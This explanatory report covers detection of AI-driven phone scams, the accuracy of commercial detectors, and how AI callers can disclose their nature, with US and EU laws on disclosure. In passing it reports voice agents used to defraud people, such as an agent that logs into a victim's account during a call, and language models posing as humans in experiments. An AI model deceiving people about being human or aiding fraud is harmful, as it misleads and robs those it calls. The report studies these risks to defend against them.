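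A real bank's fraud team could open with the same two lines, and the detector would also put the chance of a scam at 6 per cent. The bank might even send a code to confirm the customer's identity. But it could also invite the customer to hang up and ring the number printed on their card. If that invitation were 20 times more common in honest calls than in scams, it would lower the chance of a scam to 0.3 per cent. Ringing that number also lets the customer check the story without relying on the detector.

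### What the provider and the phone can each observe

The AI provider and the calling platform can examine a customer's instructions before the first call. A script in which the agent claims to work for a bank is suspicious if the customer has no connection with that bank. They can also check which tools the agent has. Fang and colleagues' agent needed a web browser to log in to the victim's account during the call, whereas an agent that gives appointment reminders needs only a diary.

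The platform can also check how many of an account's calls are flagged. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of scam calls and 5 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100 calls from each, it would flag about 80 from a fraudster and 5 from an ordinary business, so the platform could tell them apart even though the detector often misjudges single calls. This works less well for a bank's genuine fraud line. Its calls all follow a similar script, so a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge most.

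A phone can examine only the incoming call, but it can check whether the number is in the owner's contacts. Its detector works on any caller, including a human or an AI agent that runs on an open-weight model without a provider supervising it.

A telephone company can observe calling patterns across its network without listening to calls. The Korean company KT uses an AI model to pick out numbers that may belong to phone fraudsters, and the police then have those numbers blocked. About 75 per cent of reports of actual losses involved numbers linked to those the system had picked out, according to Digital Today. That figure resembles recall, and doesn't show how many legitimate numbers the system picked out.

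### Keywords, classifiers and language models

The simplest detectors search a transcript for suspicious words. They are fast and their warnings are easy to explain, but a search for "gift card" would also flag a shop phoning about a gift card order. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *A Multimodal Voice Phishing Detection System Integrating Text and Audio Analysis*, point out that keyword methods often miss context and can't detect forged audio. Their system combines a text classifier with an audio classifier.

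A classifier learns from examples of scam and honest calls. *I know my data doesn’t leave my phone* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran entirely on a phone, with one small model for transcription and another for classification. The team used 175,732 transcripts of real Korean scam calls and messages, along with ordinary calls, and kept 30 per cent of the data for testing. The classifier was right 94.23 per cent of the time. In a separate test on 1,000 scam calls, the transcription model got 14.7 per cent of the words wrong.

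A large language model can judge whether a call is a scam without special training, because it has already learned a lot about scams from general text. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tested models on real scams of many kinds. Larger models generally did better, although good instructions helped the smaller ones considerably. Language models also recognised unfamiliar scams better than models given extra training on scam examples.

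*SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean study, found that smaller models with extra training wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of honest conversations, compared with an average of 24 per cent for commercial models. The two results are compatible if extra training helps most with scams that resemble the training examples. A detector could use a small trained model on the phone for familiar scams and a larger model on a server for doubtful cases, but sending those cases to the server would reduce privacy.

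Some detectors analyse a call's audio without a transcript. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026) presents a model that processes the audio in short chunks and can use tone of voice and background sounds, such as those of a fake call centre. But transcripts worked better in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026). On 100 calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.96 with audio, 0.99 with automatic transcripts and 1.00 with transcripts corrected by a person.

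The Turkish study attributes most of the gap to the model's safety filters, which stopped it from processing calls containing swearing, intimidation or people posing as police. A detector with such filters could fail on the calls where people most need it. But the published scores fit this explanation poorly. Failing to process scam calls should lower recall, yet recall was 0.98 with both audio and automatic transcripts, and only precision fell, from 1.00 to 0.94.

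### What test scores leave out

High scores are common in this field, partly because the tests are small or artificial. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) introduces a set of 278 conversations that includes both real scams and scams written by a language model. The paper also uses a language model as a detector, and acknowledges that this could bias the results. A model may recognise scams more easily when a similar model wrote them.

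Detectors can also label a call correctly without following how the conversation develops. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (2026) tested open-source models on four tasks using Korean conversations. Some large models did well on several tasks, but models of all sizes did poorly at identifying the topic and recognising the structure of the dialogue. A detector needs to follow that structure to distinguish a bank asking a security question from a fraudster working towards a transfer.

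*AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) compared safety models, and the best one missed 4.5 per cent of scams in one set of conversations, with an F1 score of 0.90. These figures imply a precision of about 85 per cent, so roughly one alarm in seven was false. That share would probably be higher in daily life, where scams are usually far less common than in test sets.

Fraudsters can also adapt. *Talking Like a Phisher* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording scam transcripts can substantially reduce trained classifiers' accuracy.

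### Detectors already in use

Google offers Scam Detection for calls on its Pixel phones in 12 countries, and in the United States on Samsung's Galaxy S26, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. A model on the phone analyses the conversation and gives a warning by sound, vibration and on-screen message. The feature is off by default and never runs on calls with the owner's contacts. Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns that it is "not 100% accurate" but gives no error rates.

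South Korea has gone further, with its three mobile companies and Samsung all offering detectors that run on the phone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*. SK Telecom's detector looks for suspicious keywords and conversation patterns, Samsung's analyses calls from unknown numbers, and both have two levels of warning. KT's latest version, from November 2026, also analyses the caller's speaking speed and tone and shows the user the reasons for a warning, according to 차 (2026), in *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*.

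The published accuracy figures come from the companies themselves.

| Detector | Stated accuracy | Who measured it | False-alarm rate given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scam Detection | None | – | None |
| KT, first two months of 2025 service | 90.3% | KT | None |
| KT, first half of 2025 | 91.6% | KT | None |
| LG Uplus ixi-O | 95% | LG Uplus | None |

KT based its first figure on 1,528 calls that its detector had flagged, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. Of those calls, 392 came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people posing as police or prosecutors. Because the first figure covers only flagged calls, it is closer to precision than to recall and can't show how many scams the detector missed. KT admitted to false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and payments but didn't say how many, as Commsrisk complained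 in *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones*.

KT's later figure of 91.6 per cent came from a service that analysed about 14.6 million calls, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*. If that were the share of all calls that the detector judged correctly, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. KT more likely counted only some of the flagged calls, as it had before. Financial News reports that KT's target for the next version was more than 95 per cent.

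LG Uplus trained its detector on real scam calls from the police and the national forensic service, after removing personal information. The company reported about 5,500 detections a month, according to *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. Nobody outside the company can compare its 95 per cent with KT's figures without knowing how many of these detections were real scams, or how many scams the detector missed.

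### Why most alarms can be false

When scams are rare, a detector can score well in tests and still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 95 per cent of scams (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest calls (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 calls it catches 95 of the 100 scams but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest calls. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is therefore 95 / (95 + 999), or about 9 per cent.

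Someone who takes three calls a day would get about 11 false warnings and one real one in a year. They might learn to ignore the warnings before the real one came. The models with extra training in *SCRIPTMIND* have a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and would do worse. Even if they caught every scam, fewer than 5 per cent of their warnings would be real.

For 90 per cent of its alarms to be correct, a detector with the same recall could flag only about one legitimate call in 9,500. KT's detector may be that strict and miss more scams as a result, or the 90.3 per cent figure may exclude alarms that KT couldn't verify.

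Skipping calls from a person's contacts can greatly reduce false alarms. If contacts make 80 per cent of the honest calls a person receives and none of the scams, skipping them cuts false alarms from 999 to about 200 and raises the detector's precision from 9 to 32 per cent. However, a fraudster who fakes a contact's number might avoid the check.

A second signal can help even more. Suppose a separate program that recognises synthetic voices flags 60 per cent of scam calls and 2 per cent of honest ones, independently of the first detector.

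| When the phone warns | Scams flagged, of 100 | Honest calls flagged, of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words are suspicious | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Both signals are present | 57 | 20 | 74% |
| Either signal is present | 98 | 2,977 | 3% |

Requiring both signals removes 98 per cent of the false alarms but misses 38 more scams. A phone could therefore give a quiet message when it detects one signal and a loud alarm when it detects both.

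KT and LG Uplus already look for synthetic voices, but this signal will become less useful as more honest businesses use voice agents. If 30 per cent of honest calls had a synthetic voice, and a system flagged only calls with both a synthetic voice and suspicious content, only 16 per cent of flagged calls would be scams. A clinic's AI agent might also set off warnings just because its voice is synthetic.

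The Korean companies also compare callers' voices with recordings of known criminals. This method, too, may work better against human fraudsters than AI ones. A voice agent can change its voice between calls, and if a fraudster uses a popular preset voice, adding it to the recordings would also flag honest businesses that use it.

Banks can supply a signal that doesn't depend on the caller's voice or words, such as an unusual transfer during or soon after a suspicious call. KT planned to send its detections to K-Bank from April 2025 so that the bank could suspend withdrawals. It later signed an agreement with the Korea Federation of Banks to link its detections with banks' fraud systems. A bank can delay one payment while it checks, which would do much less harm to an honest caller than cutting off the call.

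Stopping a payment is also more effective than trying to recover it. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of accounts that Korean banks froze over fraud rose from 57,990 to 102,307, but the share of stolen money returned to victims fell from 35.9 to 26.3 per cent. *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야* (최, 2026) reports that fraudsters often move the money to other accounts or into cryptocurrency before the freeze.

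### Do warnings prevent losses?

Google describes an IT professional in California who took a call from someone posing as his bank. The caller knew his name and address, and the number looked right. A warning on his phone made him hang up and check his bank's app, which showed no fraudulent charge. The case shows that a warning can work, but Google chose the example, so it doesn't show how often people ignore warnings.

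KT estimated that its detector prevented 16 billion won of losses in the first two months. That equals the 392 confirmed scam calls multiplied by the average loss in a Korean phone fraud, about 41 million won. The estimate therefore assumes that everyone who took these calls would have lost that much without a warning, and that the warnings prevented every loss. If only 5 per cent of them would have paid, the warnings could have saved at most about 0.8 billion won.

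*SCRIPTMIND* tested warnings in a simulated scam. One group received no warning, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third received repeated warnings that predicted what the caller would say next. The single warning made no significant difference, while the repeated warnings made people more alert for longer. For ethical reasons, the researchers had told all participants to expect a possible scam. Participants were therefore suspicious from the start, and a single warning could add less, so the result is only weak evidence against single warnings on real calls.

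In South Korea, phone fraud cases fell by 39.9 per cent to 12,554 in the year to September 2026, and losses fell by 43.2 per cent to 632.4 billion won, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (2026). These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because some decline was likely anyway. Losses had reached a record in 2025, and this was also the first year of a broad government campaign against phone fraud.

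Losses from January to July were 53 per cent lower than a year earlier, which Edaily's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니* (2026) attributes to blocking suspicious numbers and cracking down on devices that disguise where calls come from. Warnings during calls may have contributed, but these figures can't separate their effect from that of the other measures. A company could measure it by giving warnings to a random half of consenting users, although withholding a warning from someone in danger would be hard to justify.

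### Privacy and language

Processing a call on the user's phone avoids sending it to a company, but doesn't reassure everyone. In Park and colleagues' study, 30 people tried the prototype or a version with its AI models switched off. Even after the researchers explained that everything stayed on the phone, some participants said using it felt like "being wiretapped". Most noticed little effect on their phone's performance, but more than half of those running the AI models were less satisfied with how hot the phone became while they played a game.

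Improving a detector may require real calls to leave the phone. In August 2026, LG Uplus began collecting original call audio from consenting users to train its models, according to *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화* (박, 2026). It had previously used only transcripts. The recordings could also include a friend or doctor who has not consented. *One Size Fits All?* proposes removing private details from a call before a language model checks it, with settings for how much to remove. This would help protect names and account numbers, but removing too much could also hide a scammer's request for a code.

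Matching criminals' voices raises a different privacy problem. Edaily's *"범인 동의 없어도 성문 분석"* (2026) explains that Korean law treats voiceprints as sensitive data and would normally require the criminal's consent. The government granted the companies a conditional exemption. KT and the forensic service extract features that can't be used to reconstruct the voice, and the phone makes the comparison itself. By September 2026, phones had given 5,782 "dangerous voice" warnings.

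South Korea's detectors benefit from large collections of real scam calls in Korean, which few languages have. The Turkish study's 100 calls were the first collection of their kind in Turkish. Google's detector on the Galaxy S26 worked only in English when it launched in February, according to The Tech Outlook. A person who speaks another language at home may therefore be unprotected when a fraudster calls posing as a relative. Language models can process many languages, but they still need testing on real calls in each one, because local scams, accents and banking customs differ.

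### Who should receive the warning

The person who answers the call can act fastest, but a skilled fraudster may already have gained their trust or told them to expect a warning, so someone else may be better placed to intervene. SK Telecom introduced alerts to family members in April 2026, according to the OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026), and LG Uplus offers a similar feature. In Park and colleagues' study, 17 of the 30 participants would recommend a detector to people they considered vulnerable, such as older relatives, while 13 were confident that they wouldn't fall for a scam themselves. If people have to turn the feature on, many could go without protection because they don't think they need it.

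Family alerts can also expose a private call, and a relative may be the person exploiting the phone's owner. The owner should choose who receives alerts and be able to remove recipients. An alert needs only to mention a possible scam, without a recording or transcript.

In urgent cases, LG Uplus staff go with Seoul police to visit potential victims and check their phones for malicious apps, according to GSMA's *device vishing and anti-deepvoice protection*. A visit can reach someone who has ignored every message, but visiting after every alarm would take too much time when most alarms could be false.

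If a calling platform detects a scam by one of its own customers, a warning to its usual contact, the customer, would alert the fraudster and leave the victim uninformed. Any message the platform plays as it ends the call should therefore tell the called person not to share codes or send money, and to contact their bank if they already have. The platform could also call the person back later, although a second call from an unknown company may sound like another scam.

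## How an AI caller can disclose what it is

An AI caller that identifies itself directly tells the person it calls one fact, that it is an AI, whereas a detector has to infer a caller's intentions. Disclosure matters most if people can't tell by ear that a voice is synthetic.

### Can people hear the difference?

*Can You Tell It's AI?* tested whether people can tell AI voices from human ones in the opening lines of scam calls. Two American men recorded four scripts, each once calmly and once urgently, and the researchers made matching versions with two ready-made synthetic voices. Twenty-two US adults listened to all 16 clips, which lasted 10 to 15 seconds each, and labelled each one as AI, human or unsure.

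The listeners labelled 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly. The paper describes this as worse than chance, but the researchers counted every "unsure" as a mistake, which overstates how badly the listeners did. The results for each clip imply that 11 to 21 per cent of the answers were "unsure", and that listeners who made a choice were right 42 to 47 per cent of the time. With so few listeners and clips, that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

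Listeners often took pauses, breathing and filler words as signs of a human, although the scripts for both kinds of voice included the same "uh" and "um". They took flat or very smooth delivery as a sign of AI, so they mistook some of the real men for AI. Cybersecurity courses didn't seem to help. Participants who had attended them got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group.

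*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises two other experiments in which people did somewhat better. In 2023, Mai and colleagues found that listeners spotted about 73 per cent of fake clips, in both English and Mandarin, and that hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In 2025, Barrington and colleagues found that listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI about 60 per cent of the time when the AI voices were clones from a commercial system.

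Telling AI callers from human ones with 60 per cent accuracy is of little use on the telephone. If one caller in ten is an AI, and a listener correctly identifies 60 per cent of AI callers and 60 per cent of human callers, only 14 per cent of the callers they judge to be AI will actually be AI.

A live call offers more clues than a clip, such as slow or odd replies. ViKing replied slowly, and most people who spoke to it said afterwards that they had soon noticed it was an AI. *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) describes a more recent case in Australia, where a radio journalist took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had phoned about property, was an AI. The journalist said Daniel did not at first disclose that it was an AI or that it was recording the call. Full-duplex models will remove more of these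 clues.

### Five forms of disclosure

An AI caller can identify itself in words, by how it sounds, or through a signal that only software can read.

| Form | Who must act | When the called person learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | The customer who writes the script, or the calling platform | In the first few seconds |
| Truthful answer when asked | The model's developer and the customer | Only after asking |
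| Repeated reminder | The customer or the platform | At intervals, or when something changes |
| Recognisable synthetic sound | Whoever designs the voice | Throughout the call |
| Inaudible watermark | The voice's developer, and whoever makes the phone or runs the network | When software reads the mark and displays a notice |

The simplest disclosure is an opening statement, but the person called can easily miss it. People tend to answer with "Hello, who's this?" and may talk over the first words. A full-duplex model may also stop speaking when interrupted and never finish the statement. A platform that plays a recorded disclosure instead should still check that it played to the end.

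If the agent starts talking during a voicemail greeting, the recorded message may not include the disclosure. The agent should wait for the tone and then identify itself again. People who join a call partway through also miss the opening disclosure, such as a dentist who picks up after a receptionist transfers the call, or a teenager whose parent answers and passes them the phone.

A truthful answer helps someone who joins the call late, but only if they think to ask. In the vishing experiment, listeners were often confident in their wrong answers, and a person who is sure the caller is human has no reason to ask. The agent also has to understand why someone is asking. A person who asks "Is this a recording?" usually wants to know whether a person is there, so a plain "no" from an AI would be accurate but misleading.

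Reminders can reach people who missed the opening statement. A platform could repeat the disclosure after a transfer, when it detects a new voice, and before the agent asks for a payment or personal details. Detecting a new voice is unreliable when the new person has said only "yes?". A reminder on a timer avoids that problem but interrupts people who already know they are talking to an AI.

An AI caller could disclose what it is through a recognisable sound, such as a slightly metallic voice or a soft tone under the speech. Everyone who comes to the phone would hear it, and it wouldn't take up time. It would work only if many companies used the same sound and the public learned what it meant. Flat delivery wouldn't be enough, because listeners already mistake people who speak in a monotone for machines. The sound also couldn't be high-pitched, because phones traditionally carry frequencies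 only up to about 3,400 hertz and many calls would cut it out.

A watermark is a faint pattern that the speech generator adds to the sound and that matching software can detect. *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites several methods that build the mark into the part of the synthesiser that produces the waveform. Telephone compression is particularly likely to damage a watermark, because it saves data by discarding details that people barely hear, and an inaudible mark has to be placed in those details. A stronger mark, repeated many times, is more likely to survive, but it may be audible, and the software may need several seconds of speech to read it.

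Even if a watermark survives, the called person won't know about it unless their phone or telephone company checks for it. A missing watermark doesn't prove that the caller is human, since a fraudster can use an open-weight model that doesn't add one. All five forms of disclosure therefore identify cooperative callers much better than dishonest ones.

### What to say on a booking call

A dental practice's agent could open with "Hello, I'm an AI assistant, not a person. I'm calling for Elm Street Dental to book an appointment. Is now a good time?" At 150 words a minute, the first sentence takes about three seconds.

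In the opening, the caller tells the patient both what is speaking ("I'm an AI assistant") and who is responsible for the call ("I'm calling for Elm Street Dental"). If it said "This is Anna from Elm Street Dental", the patient would know who is responsible, but the name would suggest a human receptionist. If it said only "This is an AI assistant", the patient wouldn't know whom to complain to.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. A fraudster's agent could truthfully say that it is an AI but falsely claim to represent a bank. The patient can check whether the caller represents the practice by ringing the practice on a number they already have, but they have no similar way to check whether the caller is an AI.

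"AI" is clearer than "virtual assistant", which can also mean a person who works remotely, or "automated call", which may suggest a recording that can't listen. If the patient asks whether they are talking to a real person, the agent could answer, "No, I'm an AI. Someone at the practice can ring you back if you prefer." After a transfer, it could say, "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Elm Street Dental. I was just speaking to your colleague."

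Anyone might hear a voicemail, so the agent should leave out medical details. It could say that it is an AI assistant calling for the practice and ask the patient to call the number on their appointment card. Reading out a new number would teach patients to trust numbers given by unknown callers, which fraudsters could exploit.

### Google Duplex and later assistants

Google presented Duplex in May 2018 with recordings of it phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explained that the system added "hmm"s and "uh"s to its speech. These smoothed the joins between pieces of sound and signalled that the system was still processing, as a person's hesitation does. Participants in Google's user studies found conversations with these sounds more familiar and natural.

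Google's announcement of Duplex called transparency a key part of a good experience but left open how Duplex would provide it. In the demonstration calls, Duplex didn't identify itself to the staff who answered, which raised questions about privacy. Google then said that the assistant would identify itself at the start of each call, and it later let businesses opt out, according to Fortune (2019).

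A system can fill a pause without imitating human hesitation. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) suggests a short line such as "I'm checking that now" before the model uses a tool. This gives the person being called the same information as an "uh", but more clearly.

Google kept the opening statement in its later calling features. Its "Ask for Me" feature, which still used Duplex, identified itself as automated at the start of each call, according to The Decoder's *Google wants AI to make some of your phone calls again*. A reporter who used Google's calling tool to look for a toy in local shops said it clearly introduced itself as AI (Tom's Guide's *I couldn't find a Labubu toy anywhere*).

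In the current version, Call for Me, Gemini says that it is an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf, gives the user's name, and says that it is recording the call. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) adds that the user can take over at any point, and that Gemini announces this before it leaves the call. The announcement lets the person on the other end know that the caller has changed. However, if a waiter fetches the manager, the manager will not have heard Gemini's opening disclosure.

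*Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google may let Gemini call friends and family as well as businesses. Disclosure would then matter more, because Gemini calls from the user's own number. A mother who sees her son's name on the screen expects to hear him, and on a bad line she may mistake an unfamiliar voice for his.

A clear disclosure can still confuse people. In *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유*, 김 (2026) describes a South Korean recruiter who took a call from a job applicant's AI assistant. The assistant immediately said it was an AI and asked to reschedule the applicant's interview. The recruiter had never had such a call, didn't understand at first, and thought less of the applicant for not calling personally.

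A call presented as coming from an AI may also be made by a human. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported that in September 2026, Meta tested calls by its Muse assistant that people in a call centre made. The company had turned on the test for half of its employees, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), and some staff worried about what would happen to sensitive information. Someone who believes that only software is listening may say things they wouldn't say to a stranger. A service that uses both humans and AI should therefore disclose when a human is speaking or listening, as well as when an AI is.

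### Rules for developers

Google builds the disclosure into its product, so users don't have to remember to make it. OpenAI sells models to other companies and leaves the disclosure to them. It requires developers to make clear to "end users" that they are interacting with AI, unless the context makes it obvious. This rule leaves two questions open for phone calls.

One question is whether the person being called counts as an end user. They are the one interacting with the AI, and a disclosure rule that protected only the customer who ordered the calls would achieve little, because that customer already knows the caller is an AI.

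The other is when AI use is obvious, as it is to someone who opens an app labelled as an AI assistant. It is rarely obvious to someone who answers an unexpected call from a natural voice, and the listening experiments suggest that developers shouldn't rely on the voice to reveal that the caller is an AI. A calling platform could avoid arguments about whether AI use was obvious in each case by requiring every outbound call to open with a statement that the caller is an AI.

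Developers also have to make sure their other instructions don't change the wording of a disclosure. OpenAI's prompting guide includes a sample rule for the model to vary its responses so that it "doesn't sound robotic". A model that applies this rule too broadly might turn "I'm an AI assistant" into "I'm your assistant today". According to the guide, developers can exempt phrases that must stay the same, including legal ones, and they should exempt AI disclosures too.

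A dishonest customer could instead instruct the agent to claim to be human. Developers can train a model to refuse and to answer truthfully regardless of the customer's script. This would protect the called person even if the platform never reads the script. But language models posed as people in the ViKing and romance-baiting experiments. Neither experiment measured how often a commercial voice agent would lie when someone sincerely asked whether it was human.

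A simple test would be to give each agent a human name and a script that forbids it to mention AI, then have callers ask in various ways whether it is a person. The results should separate agents that lie from those that change the subject, because an evasive answer at least gives the other person a reason to be suspicious. Callers should also repeat the question late in the call, after the model has played a human for several minutes.

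### What disclosure does to a call

Businesses have a commercial incentive not to disclose that a caller is an AI. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) measured this incentive in *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. They randomly assigned each customer to a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. The chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, after the conversation, after a purchase, or not at all.

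The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers, and about four times as much as inexperienced ones, when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent, to roughly the level of the inexperienced workers. Customers also ended these calls sooner and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same.

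Later disclosure hurt sales less. But a customer who learns about the AI only after buying can't consider it when deciding whether to buy, so the timing that is best for sales defeats much of the purpose of disclosure. Disclosing after the conversation but before the purchase is a compromise. The customer can still decline to buy, but has already given the AI their time and perhaps personal information.

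Disclosure had a much smaller effect in a more recent experiment. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls that YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that offers loads to truck drivers, made to 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call made drivers about 11 per cent less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech raised the response rate by more than 5.6 per cent and lengthened conversations by about 25 per cent. The added words still helped when the chatbot had disclosed that it was an AI.

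The purpose of the call may explain much of the difference. A driver looking for work benefits from hearing about a load, whether a person or an AI offers it, while a customer who gets an unexpected sales call may be looking for a reason to hang up. Drivers who use the platform regularly may also be more used to automated calls, and Luo and colleagues found that prior experience with AI weakened the negative effect of disclosure. An appointment reminder is more like a load offer than a sales call, so a clinic probably has less to lose from disclosure than a telemarketer does.

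The results for natural speech suggest that an agent can say that it is an AI and still sound pleasant, which is convenient for businesses. They also weaken the case for a deliberately mechanical voice. But the filler words made drivers more willing to share information with the chatbot, which would be a disadvantage on a call from a fraudster.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers. By day five, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than the human callers. Human callers then took over all the debts, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed further over the next 11 months.

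Borrowers were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. But the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to follow through. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

This experiment compared AI callers with human ones and didn't vary whether the AI disclosed what it was, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. Some of the gap comes from the AI's weaker conversation, and the human callers also made nearly one more call a day. If the explanation about promises is right, though, disclosure would reduce repayments among borrowers who would otherwise have taken the AI for a person.

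Some people may prefer a machine in this situation. Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors, according to a Help Net Security article of that title. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI messages, including trust and perceived fairness, among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Two of the three researchers work for a debt-collection company, which has an interest in the result. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a field experiment with 70,000 job applicants, found that those interviewed by AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans.

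Figures on hang-ups are less reliable. An article from the International Franchise Association reports that callers abandon 4 per cent of calls answered by people and nearly 25 per cent of those answered by disclosed AI. The figures come from Answering Service Care, which sells call answering by people and analysed more than a million calls. Callers were not randomly assigned to a person or an AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. These were also calls to businesses, and people who call a business may behave differently from people who receive a call from an AI.

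The same article cites a survey in which 22 per cent of Americans said they would hang up at once on an AI, and 37 per cent said they lose trust in brands that hide one. A business that conceals its AI may therefore make a sale but lose the customer later, and an experiment on a single sales call would miss that loss. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that many businesses also hang up when an AI phones on a customer's behalf.

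People who know they are talking to an AI may also tolerate delays less, according to evidence cited in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers. Faster models should help. A short explanation of why the company uses AI might help too, and researchers at the University of Cologne registered a trial of such a message on customer service calls (*Justification for AI Use*, 2025).

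### Objections to universal disclosure

Some people object that disclosure makes the called person worse off. If patients hang up on an AI calling to remind them of an appointment, they miss treatment because of a prejudice against machines. Luo and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since customers rated the same chatbot lower once they knew it was a chatbot.

But people can have good reasons for not wanting to deal with an AI, such as doubts about who will keep the recording or whether anyone can correct a mistake. The practice can also limit the harm by having staff call the patients who are put off by the disclosure. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients would respond to an undisclosed AI, and disclosure reduces that number by 11 per cent, as it did with the truck drivers. The practice would lose 88 responses. Calling those patients for three minutes each would take staff about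 four and a half hours, which is a modest amount of work to avoid misleading the other 912.

Universal disclosure might also make fraud easier. If every honest AI caller identifies itself, people may assume that any caller who doesn't is human, and trust a fraudster's agent more. This is a reason to teach people that a caller who doesn't disclose being an AI may still be one, but a weak reason to let honest companies conceal their agents, because people would then have even less information. The ViKing results also suggest that knowing a caller is an AI doesn't protect people much.

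The most difficult cases involve people who, because of a disability, type or select words that a device reads aloud in a synthetic voice. A rule that applied to every synthetic voice would make them introduce themselves as machines, and some of the people they called would hang up. A phone that displayed "AI caller" whenever it detected a watermark would also identify them as machines, without asking them.

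Disclosure is usually meant to tell people that no human is choosing the words, so a rule could depend on who chooses the words instead of on whether the voice is synthetic. Someone who types each sentence would then have nothing to disclose. A phone could display "synthetic voice", which is accurate for both an AI caller and a person who types, but even that label might make people hang up on a disabled caller.

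This rule leaves borderline cases. Some software could expand two typed words into a full sentence, which the speaker might approve or let go out unread. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Translate speaks for a person in another language, so the person chooses the meaning but not the exact words. A reasonable test is whether a human follows the conversation and can correct each reply. A caller using translation software could still mention it, because the other person needs to know that a misunderstanding may be a translation error.

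Other people can't easily use the phone at all and may want an agent to make the whole call. Loosemore (2026) asks in *AI Agents Hit The Phones* whether accepting such a call could be a "reasonable adjustment", the term in British equality law for a change to a service that lets disabled people use it. Some businesses may hang up on any agent that says it is an AI. If the agent posed as human, some of these calls would get through, but the customer would lose the service whenever someone noticed. It would be safer for the business to accept agents that disclose what they are and check that they have the customer's permission. The agent would need to say that it is an AI calling for that customer, but not that the customer has a disability.

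## Laws that require AI callers to identify themselves

When an AI caller says "I'm an AI assistant, calling for Elm Street Dental," it discloses that it is an AI and names the business it is calling for. US federal rules require the business's name but not the AI disclosure, while Maine's chatbot law requires the AI disclosure but not the name. Other laws require the audio to carry a mark that only software can read, so a spoken disclosure can't satisfy them.

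Suppose the practice's agent phones a patient to move an appointment, and its voice could pass for a person's.

| Duty | On this call | Laws that impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the business | "I'm calling for Elm Street Dental" | FCC rules on artificial and prerecorded voices |
| Disclose the AI | "I'm an AI assistant" | Maine, if the patient could take the agent for a person; Utah, if the patient asks; the EU, unless it is obvious |
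| Mark the audio | Nothing the patient can hear | California's AI Transparency Act; the EU |

The practice using the agent must identify itself, and the company that generates the voice must mark the audio as AI-generated. In Maine and Utah, the business that uses the agent is responsible for disclosing that it is an AI. In the EU, the company that provides the agent is responsible.

### The FCC's 2024 proposal

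The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so the existing requirement to identify the caller applies to calls that use them. That August it proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI as well, and the Federal Register published the proposal for comment.

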